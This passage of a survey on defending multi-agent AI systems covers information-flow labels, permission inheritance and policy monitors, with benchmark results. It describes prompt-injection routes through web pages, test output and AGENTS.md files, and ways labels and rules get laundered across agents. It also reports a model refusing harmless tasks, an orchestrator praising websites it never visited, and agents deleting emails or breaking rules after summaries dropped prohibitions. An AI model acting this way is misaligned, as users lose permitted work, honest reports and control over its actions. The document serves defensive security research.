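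2. The summary crosses to the mail agent together with its label, "readers Ana and Ben; untrusted".
3. The mail agent's planning model reads the message and writes a program that fetches the variable by name and passes it to the mail tool.
4. The mail agent's interpreter runs the program. If a policy on readers is in force, it compares the label with the recipient and blocks the mail, because Cara isn't a permitted reader. The same mail to Ben would pass.

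The rule about `message` protects the mail agent's plan by keeping any instruction hidden in the web page from reaching its planning model. Without the label, the salaries could reach Cara.

The rule covers all tool output, even from trusted sources. If a date comes from Ana's own calendar, the orchestrator still has to send it as a variable instead of writing it into the instruction. This is stricter than necessary, but it means the interpreter doesn't need a way to tell trusted tools from untrusted ones.

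This should restore control-flow integrity. Replacing each call to a child in the orchestrator's program with the program that the child writes gives one expanded plan. Every child plans from a message that contains only trusted text, so trusted text determines the whole expanded plan. Untrusted data can still determine which of two prepared requests a child receives. The current software may also not fully achieve this integrity, because the interpreter it inherits from CaMeL misses some dependencies created by branches.

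### How well multi-CaMeL works

To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. They divided the tools in each of its four settings among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. In the office setting, for instance, separate agents handle email, the calendar and files. Without CaMeL, this change moved each model's success rate on the harmless tasks by about 5 percentage points at most.

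They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of the 97 harmless tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL on each agent | Attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
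| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. The other three already had rates close to zero without CaMeL, and Flash Lite may be too weak to carry out an attacker's task reliably.

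Only about nine of 4,745 attacks got past individual CaMeL, so multi-CaMeL had little room to improve on this benchmark. But all the attacks that got through were cases of boundary laundering, as the theory predicts. The benchmark is for single agents, and attacks aimed at the hand-off would probably succeed more often.

Estimates of how much CaMeL lowers task success differ between benchmarks. On AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four subagents answer questions about industrial equipment, individual CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 points on average and multi-CaMeL by a further 3.2. The corresponding losses for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional loss modest, which is fair for these two models on this benchmark. On MultiAgentDojo, however, the additional loss from multi-CaMeL was 7 points for GPT-5.5,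 about 13 for GPT-4.1 and about 15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Fable 5's results are hard to interpret because it often refused harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

Completed tasks can also make the system look better than it is. In one run, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote praise for the "clean design" before any agent had visited either site, and the messaging agent sent it. Peters-Gill and colleagues present this as a completed task. No injection in the pages could have corrupted the feedback, because it wasn't based on their content.

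For Ana, the biggest gap is that every test ran with no data policies switched on. The results concern who controls the agents' plans, not whether the label "readers Ana and Ben" holds across several agents or how many tasks would fail once the software enforced it. With FIDES, the checks caused most of the lost tasks, so multi-CaMeL would probably lose more tasks with policies on than these figures show.

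### When a subagent returns the wrong data

Most of the failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues also describe a less noticeable failure on AssetOpsBench. When some subagents couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates in the request, they returned data for a nearby machine or period. The parent agent had written its program in advance and continued as if it had received the data it asked for.

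Labels can't reveal that a subagent has returned the wrong data. If it can't find this year's salary file and returns last year's, the label is still "readers Ana and Ben", and every check gives the same result as it would for the right file. The orchestrator could request the year along with the file and compare it in an `if` statement, but only if its planning model includes that check in the plan beforehand.

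### Subagents that read the data and still act

multi-CaMeL keeps tool output away from every planning model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system called ELBA that lets a subagent read untrusted data and keep its tools, with labels limiting what it can do afterwards.

The parent starts the subagent in an isolated block with its own context label. That label becomes more restrictive as the subagent reads, and each tool checks the label before acting. When the subagent finishes, it returns its answer to the parent as a sealed, labelled value. The parent can open this value or pass it to a tool unopened, like a variable in FIDES.

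A web subagent could therefore read Ana's web page, find a link to a second page and open it, if the rules allow that fetch in an untrusted context. In CaMeL, the planning model would have had to account for the link in advance.

The test of ELBA's label checks was more demanding than most because it simulated a model that always gives in to attacks. Whenever a subagent read planted text, the developers replaced its task with that text. They did this because current models resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack setting without label checks, so the ordinary benchmark could not show whether the checks helped. In the simulation, each of four models faced 735 attacked tasks. Between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded without the checks, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them.

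Under attack, the agents again completed far fewer tasks with checks (294 to 351 of 735) than without them (494 to 558). ELBA still completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies.

### How much carrying the labels matters

All of these designs need somebody to label the sources correctly. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model and some rules about tools to assign labels while the system runs. Its seven labels cover risks such as reading sensitive data, using credentials and sending something outside. The software copies the labels along every delegation, message and rewrite, and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path from source to sink.

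With all seven labels passing between agents, the defence lowered the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7% on four benchmarks of harmful agent behaviour. Dai and colleagues then let only three of the labels cross between agents and kept the other four local to the step where they arose. Attack success rose to 22.8%, even though the check at the sink stayed the same. The lighter labelling did not help with harmless tasks either, where completion fell slightly, from 90.6% to 88.7%. This comparison is useful because it isolates the hand-off from the rest of the defence.

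SafeFlow's labels are less dependable than CaMeL's because a model can miss a risk. When Dai and colleagues wrapped the harmful requests in a known jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), the attack success rate rose to 32.3%. *DelegateGuard* avoids this weakness by having the software that connects to each data source assign the labels. For instance, the email connector marks private threads, and an agent can't remove the mark by declaring the text harmless. This works only for restrictions the connector already has information about.

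### Agents that share a memory

Besides requests and answers, many systems also pass data through a shared memory, where one agent leaves notes and another finds them later. These notes aren't addressed to a particular agent, so each note's label has to be stored with it, and any later note based on it needs a label too.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the join from Denning's lattice to notes that agents write from earlier records. The software lets an agent read a note only if that agent may read every record the note is based on. It also stores each note's sources, so revoking a source later can affect the notes derived from it.

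MAP-Graph was compared with a memory that stores detailed restrictions on each record but doesn't pass them on to derived notes. In 2,700 invented tasks, 43% of agents' attempts at unauthorised reads succeeded against that memory, and none succeeded against MAP-Graph. The zero isn't surprising, since the benchmark supplied correct labels and the software checked them before every read. The 43% is more informative because it suggests how much leaks when each record has a good label but summaries lose it.

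Judging such systems only by their final results can hide unauthorised reads. When Wang and colleagues switched off the check on readers, every attempted unauthorised read succeeded. The share of tasks handled successfully still rose from 95.0% to 96.0%, because the agents had more information to work with. A later check stopped most of the forbidden actions, so a developer who looked only at final results would have preferred this version.

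The default for unlabelled data also matters here. If a note has no sources with recorded restrictions, MAP-Graph opens it to every agent working on the task. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, is safer because it keeps each agent's memory private until somebody explicitly shares it, and it never shares highly sensitive entries automatically.

### Peers, loops and outside agents

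multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only trees. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to systems in which several parents call the same agent, as long as the agent starts afresh for each parent. If it remembered an earlier conversation, untrusted data from one parent's task could enter its plan for another.

Labels are harder to preserve when agents form loops or work as equals. The argument for multi-CaMeL relies on expanding a single user's request into a complete plan, but agents that message each other freely may have no single request to start from. For these cases, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose that data should never become more trusted by crossing from one agent to another, but they leave the proof to future work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) found in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that the layout of the agents affects how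 far restrictive labels spread. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to record where agents' data come from and found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain.

Another problem arises when the other agent belongs to somebody else. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegating work to such agents, hides their internal state by design. *A2ABreak* (2026) points out that the sender can't verify what a remote agent does with the data it receives.

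A sender can write the restriction into the text, but this works only if models follow it. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tested how such wording affects whether an agent sends data. An agent read a customer record and could either pass it on to a remote agent or stop. The record was headed "confidential", headed "public", or had no heading, but was otherwise the same. Claude Sonnet 5 sent customer details in 1 of 40 trials with the confidential heading, 5 of 40 with no heading and 37 of 40 with the public heading. Three versions of GPT-5.6 sent nothing with the confidential heading or no heading, and sent details in 0, 5 and 10 of 40 trials with the public heading.

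Without a heading, the models sent so little that the experiment can't show whether a "confidential" heading helps. It does show that a line of text can loosen a restriction a lot with one model and not at all with another. Anyone who can edit the heading may be able to release the record.

A cryptographic signature can prevent this kind of tampering. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), software signs a trust label together with the data, so that an intermediate agent can't forge the label or move it to other data. The software also keeps its own record of what has influenced each context instead of relying on the label an agent presents. Signing a message only to prove who sent it would not be enough, because an authenticated message can still contain malicious instructions (*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, 2026).

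An outside agent can ignore even a signed label. The sender can reliably check the label only before the data leave, so it makes sense to treat a request to an outside agent as a sink, like an email. Before Ana's orchestrator can send the salary summary to another company's agent for translation, that company has to be among the permitted readers.

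## Can rules and permissions be passed down to subtasks as well?

Restriction labels describe data, so they don't enforce rules about actions, such as "spend at most 500 euros" or "never delete files". These rules have to reach subagents some other way, and how reliably they do depends mostly on where they are stored.

### Four places to keep a rule

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for running agents in regulated businesses, ranks four places by how hard it is for an agent to get around a rule kept there. The same order roughly holds for how reliably a rule reaches a subagent:

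| Place | "Never delete files" in that place | How it reaches a subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | a sentence in the instructions | only if the parent repeats it, and the subagent may still ignore it |
| Orchestration code | a check in the program that passes on tool calls | automatically, if the subagent's calls go through the same program |
| Tool | a file tool that refuses to delete | automatically, whenever the subagent uses that tool |
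| External policy system | file permissions set outside the agent's process | automatically, on every system the organisation controls |

The ranking is based on how the four places work, not on measurements, and it has exceptions. A file tool that blocks deletions is little help if the subagent can also delete the file with a one-line script on the command line. Every purchase goes through the payment gateway, but the gateway can't apply a 500-euro limit to Ana's task unless it receives information about which purchases belong to that task.

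An organisation can impose controls on every agent only while it governs all of them, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. For agents that belong to somebody else, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the sending agent describe its limits in ordinary language. The receiving agent would turn them into rules for its own environment and return a record of what it did. Like a restriction written into a message, this works only if the receiving agent follows it.

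Current products use several of these places at once. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a delegation benchmark, describes the usual pattern in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor. A subagent gets its own context, a specialised prompt and a short list of permitted tools. Software can enforce the tool list, but the prompt works only if the model follows it. Claude Code's built-in subagents also inherit its permission rules.

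Sometimes a product states a limit on authority only in text that the model reads. *Where the check lives* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent called Foma, describes, second-hand, a test version of Claude Code in which several sessions work together. Messages between sessions carry trust labels, including a notice that another session cannot grant extra permissions. By this account, permission prompts and a classifier block some commands, but the labels are only text in the messages.

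### How often text loses a rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break written rules after software shortens their history. Each of nine tasks began with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100 or on emails to outsiders. The agent then did some harmless work before receiving a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After a single round of summarising, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs. The violation rate for the purchase limit rose by 43 percentage points.

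The summaries explain most of this. In a sample of 81 summarised sessions, agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 cases where the summary had dropped it, and in none of the 18 where the summary had kept it. The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. If handoffs work the same way, a subagent that usually follows rules can't make up for an orchestrator that leaves them out.

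Chen's summaries were unusually short, which makes the loss look worse. Agents broke the rules in 7% of runs when the limit was 300 words, compared with 28% when it was 15. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also found losses with ordinary summaries on long programming tasks. The instructions contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three, and by the tenth about two were missing.

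Prohibitions seem especially likely to get lost. In real sessions between programmers and agents, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete and adds "Don't act until I tell you to". The summary omits that instruction and describes the task as deleting emails. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten.

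With a single agent, Chen had the software reinsert the rules after every summary, which added only about 47 tokens, and violations fell back to zero. Rules in the system message (the developer's standing instructions, which many programs don't summarise) also survived. But a subagent usually starts with its own system message, so the software would have to copy the rules there as well.

No one has yet measured well how often ordinary delegation loses a rule. Salle and colleagues leave subagents to future work, and the handoff experiments by Sun and colleagues used conditions chosen to be hard to preserve.

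### What a subagent inherits in SARC

In SARC, an agent inherits all the rules of the agent that calls it, so the calling agent doesn't have to repeat them. Each rule is a record with five fields: where the rule comes from, how strict it is, a test, when the test runs, and the response if an action fails the test.

If subtasks don't inherit rules, an agent can get around any rule by delegating. For example, an orchestrator that may not delete files could ask a subagent without that rule to tidy up a folder, and the subagent might delete files to do it. Besanson calls this constraint laundering. It resembles the boundary laundering in multi-agent CaMeL, except that here a forbidden action crosses the boundary instead of untrusted text.

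Inheriting a rule is no use if the subagent can't evaluate it. Suppose a rule limits purchases according to a customer's risk profile, and the agent making the payment has never seen the profile. SARC then moves the check up the chain. If an agent at level i declared the rule and an agent at level j is about to act, the check runs at level

j′ = max { k between i and j : the agent at level k has the information for the test }.

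If the orchestrator (level 0) and a purchasing agent (level 1) have the profile but the payment agent (level 2) doesn't, the check happens at the purchasing agent's level. Some level always qualifies, because SARC assumes that the agent that declared the rule could evaluate it. Besanson chooses the qualifying level furthest down the chain so that the check uses information as close as possible to the action.

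An orchestrator that takes over a check from a subagent has to run it before handing out the work, when it may not yet know what the subagent will buy or at what price. It can still apply a rule about the customer at that point, but it often can't apply one about the amount.

Checks also take time, which adds up as agents inherit more rules. An agent three levels down might inherit twelve. In SARC, each rule has a time limit for its check, and an agent that can't finish in time must refuse the job rather than skip the check. Simple tests add little delay. Besanson puts a comparison of amounts at microseconds to a few milliseconds, while a strong model may take tens of seconds to respond. Significant delay comes from tests that rely on another model's judgment, and Besanson advises against those.

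Permissions follow a stricter principle. An agent may do only what everybody above it in the chain may also do:

authority at level k = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ),

where p₀ is the person who started the task and the others are agents. For example:

- Ana may read files, buy things and send mail
- the orchestrator may do the same
- the subagent may read files, buy things and delete files

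The intersection is reading and buying. As with lists of readers, another step can shrink the set but never enlarge it. This works only if each tool receives and checks the authority of the whole chain. If the file tool checks only the subagent's own login, it will allow the deletion.

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task and saw no violations of strict rules when the tests were exact. The design nearly guaranteed this result, since the software checked each purchase before making it. The result provides little evidence about how easily a company could write exact tests for its own rules.

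### Three subagents and one budget

Intersecting permissions doesn't limit totals across subagents. If Ana and her subagents each have a 500-euro limit, every subagent can still spend the full 500, so together they can exceed Ana's limit, like Zhou and Zhang's two purchasing agents.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to organise a team event for at most 500 euros. The orchestrator creates three subagents, for catering, a room and printing, and gives each of them the full limit. The alternative is a single counter, which all three have to use:

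| Purchase | Limit copied to each subagent | Shared counter |
|---|---|---|
| Catering, 220 euros | allowed | allowed, 280 left |
| Room, 210 euros | allowed | allowed, 70 left |
| Printing, 150 euros | allowed | refused |
| Total spent | 580 euros | 430 euros |

With copied limits, no check on a single subagent would notice the extra 80 euros.

The orchestrator could instead divide the money in advance, say 200 euros for catering, 200 for the room and 100 for printing. This keeps the total within budget without the subagents having to communicate. But the catering agent would have to turn down the 220-euro offer even if printing turned out to cost only 30 euros, so a counter is better unless costs are predictable.

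*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for distributed agents, requires that a child's budget never exceed what remains of its parent's. This works only if the parent's remaining budget shrinks as soon as the parent allocates money to a child. If it shrinks only when money is spent, a parent with 500 euros can give 500 euros to each of three children before the first purchase, and every grant satisfies the rule.

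A counter can fail in a similar way. After the catering purchase, 280 euros remain. If the room and printing agents both read the counter at that moment, their purchases of 210 and 150 euros each seem affordable, but together they overspend by 80. The software therefore has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, then release the reservation if the purchase falls through. Not all systems that share records between agents work this way. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe a commercial system whose shared record may lag briefly behind events. They consider this sufficient for most rules but admit that it could miss violations when many agents act at once. With a shared budget, such a lag can lead to overspending.

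The same gap appears wherever a limit applies to one agent or one action. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, each agent could take at most 100 steps, but an orchestrator could run up to 128 subagents at a time, so together they could take 12,800 steps without any of them exceeding its limit. An example rule in SARC requires human approval for orders of 50,000 euros or more. Two orders of 30,000 euros would not need approval under that rule, even though they total 60,000 euros.

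The rule "Never delete files" has none of these problems, because if each subagent follows it, the subagents together delete nothing. The system can therefore pass the same rule to every subagent. The hard part is recognising which actions delete files.

### Giving each subagent fewer permissions

The orchestrator can give a subagent only the permissions its subtask needs, instead of listing what it must not do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes implicit delegation, where software infers permission from an instruction or a session, from explicit delegation, which produces a concrete object such as a token. A capability is one such object, and it grants one type of action on particular things, such as writing files in one folder. Attenuating a capability means making a narrower version of it for somebody else. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists further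 limits a delegation can carry, including an expiry time, a condition such as a region, and a maximum number of times agents may pass it on.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built and tested such a system for coding agents, called CapScope. It works in four steps:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes the permissions that the whole job will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as a ceiling.
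2. When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, it also requests permissions for the subagent.
3. The software discards any requested permission that exceeds the ceiling. It stores the others outside the model's context, where no text can change them.
4. Before every tool call, the software checks the permissions of the agent that made the call.

Suppose a developer asks an AI system to fix some failing login tests. One subagent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the code. An attacker has planted instructions in the test output to replace a signing key, which would let the attacker forge logins. The file with the key is ordinary source code, so a list of forbidden files probably wouldn't include it. The runner reads the instructions and may try to follow them, but it has no permission to write to files.

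CapScope departs from SARC's strict intersection here. Its orchestrator can grant the patcher permission to write even if it has only read permission itself, because the ceiling for the whole task, not the orchestrator's own permissions, limits what it can grant. Under SARC, the orchestrator would need write permission too, which would be a drawback in this setting because it also reads files that an attacker may have altered.

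Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small repair tasks, with planted instructions in five kinds of places. Each arrangement had 75 runs:

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack worked | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
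| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions was nearly useless because the attacks involved actions that are normal in a software project. The shared policy did better, but it had to include every permission any agent needed, so the runner got write permission because the patcher needed it. Most of the improvement came from giving the agents different permissions.

Runs with CapScope took about twice as long as runs without restrictions, partly because agents kept trying after a refusal. They attempted the planted action in 34 runs and repeated the attempt in 27 of those. A person watching could have stopped them earlier. Two of the seven failed repairs required a write permission that the initial ceiling had left out.

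All three successful attacks used AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the software loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still work. A grant may include more permissions than the subtask needs, or the planted text may influence how the orchestrator describes the subtask and therefore which permissions the subagent gets. In both cases, the ceiling limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

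The experiment used one inexpensive model and small projects, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger work. CapScope also checks commands but not everything they set off. For example, permission to run a project's tests includes permission to run whatever code they contain, which could delete files.

### Rules about a sequence of actions

Some rules can't be judged from one action at all. "Send nothing before the security review" permits and forbids the same email, depending on what happened earlier. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of the whole path:

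π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1,

where A is the agent, P the steps it has taken so far, s the action it proposes, and Σ a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The number is the probability that the action breaks the rule. Ordinary access control is the special case that looks only at the agent and the type of action. A prompt isn't a case at all, since it makes some paths less likely without checking any of them.

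The shared record matters when agents delegate, because a check that sees only one agent's steps can miss a violation that arises from contact between agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help. Each agent acts within its own permissions, but the contact between them may break the rule.

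For most rules, software can track a few values, such as the highest sensitivity of the data so far and whether an approval has taken place, instead of storing and rereading every step. Kaptein and colleagues leave open what a subagent's path should add to its parent's values when the subagent finishes, but they suggest at least the sensitivity level and any barriers it touched. Their paper reports no experiments. They also identify a gap that matters for coding agents. If an agent writes a script and runs it, running it counts as a single step under the policy, whatever the script does.

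*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap by monitoring the operating system instead of the agent's requests. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network traffic. It records which files the command's processes read, write, copy and delete, and which addresses they contact. If the policy allows all of these actions, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise, it discards them.

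Tether counts an action as a deletion whether it comes from a command, a script or a program that the script started. It also labels files and updates the labels as data moves. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a report to an outside website. When the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report and repeats the same upload command, Tether blocks it. Tether keeps the label with the file, so neither the prompt nor the agent has to carry it.

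Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents. Tether stopped all 344 attacks that used actions it can follow, and wrongly blocked something in 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. Giving that model Tether's policy as text reduced the wrong blocks to 3.5%, but also reduced the share of attacks caught to 89.2%. Both versions missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

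The perfect score leaves out many cases. Tether can't yet track databases or processes that continue in the background, though it can block them entirely. Sistla and colleagues also estimate that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other require a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted edit to a file is malicious, and no monitor of this kind can make that judgement. They refined their policy by trying it on runs from the benchmarks, so it may make more mistakes on new tasks.

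If a subagent's commands go through the same monitor, the same policy should apply to them without anyone repeating it, although the published tests don't cover delegation. Tether's policy language can compare labels and check whether a file or address is on a list, but it can't keep running totals. It can therefore enforce a ban on deleting files in a folder, while Ana's 500-euro limit still needs a counter where payments are sent.

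## What do labels miss when information travels through decisions?

Labels like Tether's follow data that an agent copies or rewrites, but an agent can also reveal a secret through its choices. Suppose Ana asks her agent to plan the yearly staff talks from the salary file. For every employee who earns less than 40,000 euros, the orchestrator creates a subtask called "discuss a raise", and a scheduling agent sends the appointment to Cara, who keeps the calendar. Dan's appointment contains his name but no figures. If Cara knows the rule, she can infer that Dan earns less than 40,000 euros and that anyone without an appointment earns at least that much.

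This is an implicit flow, meaning that the action, or its absence, carries the information and no data moves. The safe rule is to give everything a model writes the label of the model's context. That rule would cover Dan's appointment, because the model wrote it after reading the salary file. Systems that label values separately to block fewer harmless actions need another way to label the decision.

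### How much a choice can reveal

If Cara can tell k outcomes apart, one choice reveals at most log₂ k bits on average. An appointment and no appointment are two outcomes, so that choice reveals at most one bit. If the orchestrator chose among a raise, a bonus, a warning and no subtask, there would be four outcomes, and the choice could reveal up to two bits.

A single choice can reveal much more than the average. If only one employee in a hundred earns less than 40,000 euros, a choice reveals about 0.08 bits on average, because most employees get no appointment, as Cara already expected. But when an employee does get an appointment, Cara learns log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, about that person.

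The information revealed also adds up across choices. An orchestrator that makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each of 200 employees can reveal up to 200 bits in one job. Running the same job again on the same file adds little, but if the threshold changes each time, n runs with k possible outcomes each can reveal up to n · log₂ k bits. Ten yes-or-no outcomes are enough to distinguish 1,024 salary bands.

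### The assignment that never ran

The usual remedy is to label the point of control as well as the data. While a program is inside a branch that depends on a salary, the software adds the salary's label to everything the program writes or sends. Dan's appointment then gets the label "readers Ana and Ben", and the check at the calendar stops it from reaching Cara.

This covers the branch that the program takes, but a branch that it skips can leak too. J. S. Fenton described the problem in 1974 and Denning rewrote it as ordinary code, according to Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. With Dan's salary as the secret, the example looks like this:

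```
flag = True
result = True
if salary < 40000:
    flag = False
if flag:
    result = False
```

Both variables start out public. The two possible runs go as follows:

| Step | Salary below 40,000 | Salary 40,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First `if` | runs; `flag` becomes False and secret | skipped; `flag` stays True and public |
| Second `if` | skipped; `result` stays True and public | runs; `result` becomes False and stays public |
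| At the end | `result` is True and public | `result` is False and public |

Either way, `result` ends up public and shows whether Dan earns less than 40,000 euros. In the middle column, `result` kept its value because of the secret, but the software changes a label only when it runs an assignment.

One way to close the gap is to read the whole program before it runs and raise the label of every variable that either branch could change. That is difficult for an agent whose model writes more code during the run. The other way is to forbid the program from changing a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret condition. In the example, the run with the low salary would stop at `flag = False`, and the run with the high salary would finish. Anyone who can see whether the program finished still learns whether the salary is low or high, but the program can no longer store that in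 a public variable and use it later.

Both remedies raise false alarms. If the first branch set `flag` to True, its existing value, nothing would leak, but the rule would still stop the program.

### What CaMeL misses and FIDES permits

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter has the gap Fenton described. It correctly blocks an email that the program sends directly inside a branch with a secret condition, but it raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. multi-CaMeL inherits this gap.

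A second leak occurs outside the interpreter. When a policy stops a CaMeL program, ordinary Python code around the interpreter lets the planning model try again. Whether the policy stopped the program can depend on a secret, and the surrounding code doesn't track that. Most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of one bit per run, but untracked retries can leak many bits in a single job. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, which presumably helps but has no formal guarantee. multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out, it doesn't retry failed programs.

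FIDES leaves some implicit flows untracked on purpose. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy for their label tracking. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that look the same to an outsider, and let g be the combined effect of the steps that the agent takes when it starts from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look the same to the outsider.

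Suppose Dan earns 35,000 euros in d₁ and 45,000 in d₂. In d₁, the agent creates a standard appointment. The same step would create the same appointment in d₂, so the condition holds. In d₂, the agent does nothing, and doing nothing in d₁ would also satisfy the condition. Cara can tell the two cases apart only because the agent took different steps, and the definition doesn't cover differences between the steps taken in each case. It also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages.

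Costa and colleagues defend this as a practical compromise and point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, an older system for tracking private data on phones, made the same one. Garby and colleagues object that programs can leak information efficiently through control flow, and that the guarantee is weakest where data and instructions are interchangeable, as they are for a language model. How much this matters depends on the secret. A few bits reveal little of a long contract, but one bit is enough to show whether Dan's salary is above a threshold.

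### A language in which every decision has a label

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to track these flows throughout. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language made of functions. Labels are attached to every value, to the point of control, and to the conversation with the model. A program can ask the model something, work in a temporary copy of the conversation, or clear the conversation. To create a quarantined model, the program clears a temporary copy before asking its question, so developers can choose where to use one.

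LLMbda treats the conversation like a variable with its own label. Suppose a program adds the message "plan a talk about a raise" to a public conversation only if Dan's salary is low. If the salary is high, the program adds nothing, the conversation stays public, and the model's next answer could reveal which case occurred. LLMbda therefore stops the program when the program tries to add the message. If the model answers with code, that code runs under the conversation's label, so its results are at least as restricted as what the model had read.

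The main theorem is a form of noninterference, the standard under which Cara must see the same thing whatever the secret is. Models answer at random, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let μ(x) be the probability that Cara sees outcome x when Dan's salary is low, and ν(x) the probability when it is high. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the run never finishes, which includes runs that a label check stops. Strict noninterference would require μ = ν. Garby and colleagues prove something weaker, which they call termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. There must be a single set of values ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

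μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every outcome x.

The smallest possible ω takes the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome, so the condition holds exactly when those larger values add up to at most 1. Some invented numbers show what this permits:

| Example | Low salary: appointment / none / unfinished | High salary: appointment / none / unfinished | Sum of the larger values | Permitted |
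|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | yes |
| B | 0.9 / 0.1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.9 / 0 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | no |
| C | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 | yes |

A termination-insensitive condition allows the leak in example C. The program makes an appointment if the salary is low and otherwise never finishes, so whether it finishes reveals the whole bit. If every run finishes, the probabilities in μ and in ν each add up to 1, and the condition forces μ and ν to be equal. If runs finish only some of the time, the statistical distance between μ and ν is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.1 in example A.

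In the proof, ω is given by the outcome probabilities of a modified program that replaces every computation Cara may not see with an empty value. This program behaves identically for both salaries. It also produces each visible outcome at least as often as the real program, because it can't get stuck in the parts it skips.

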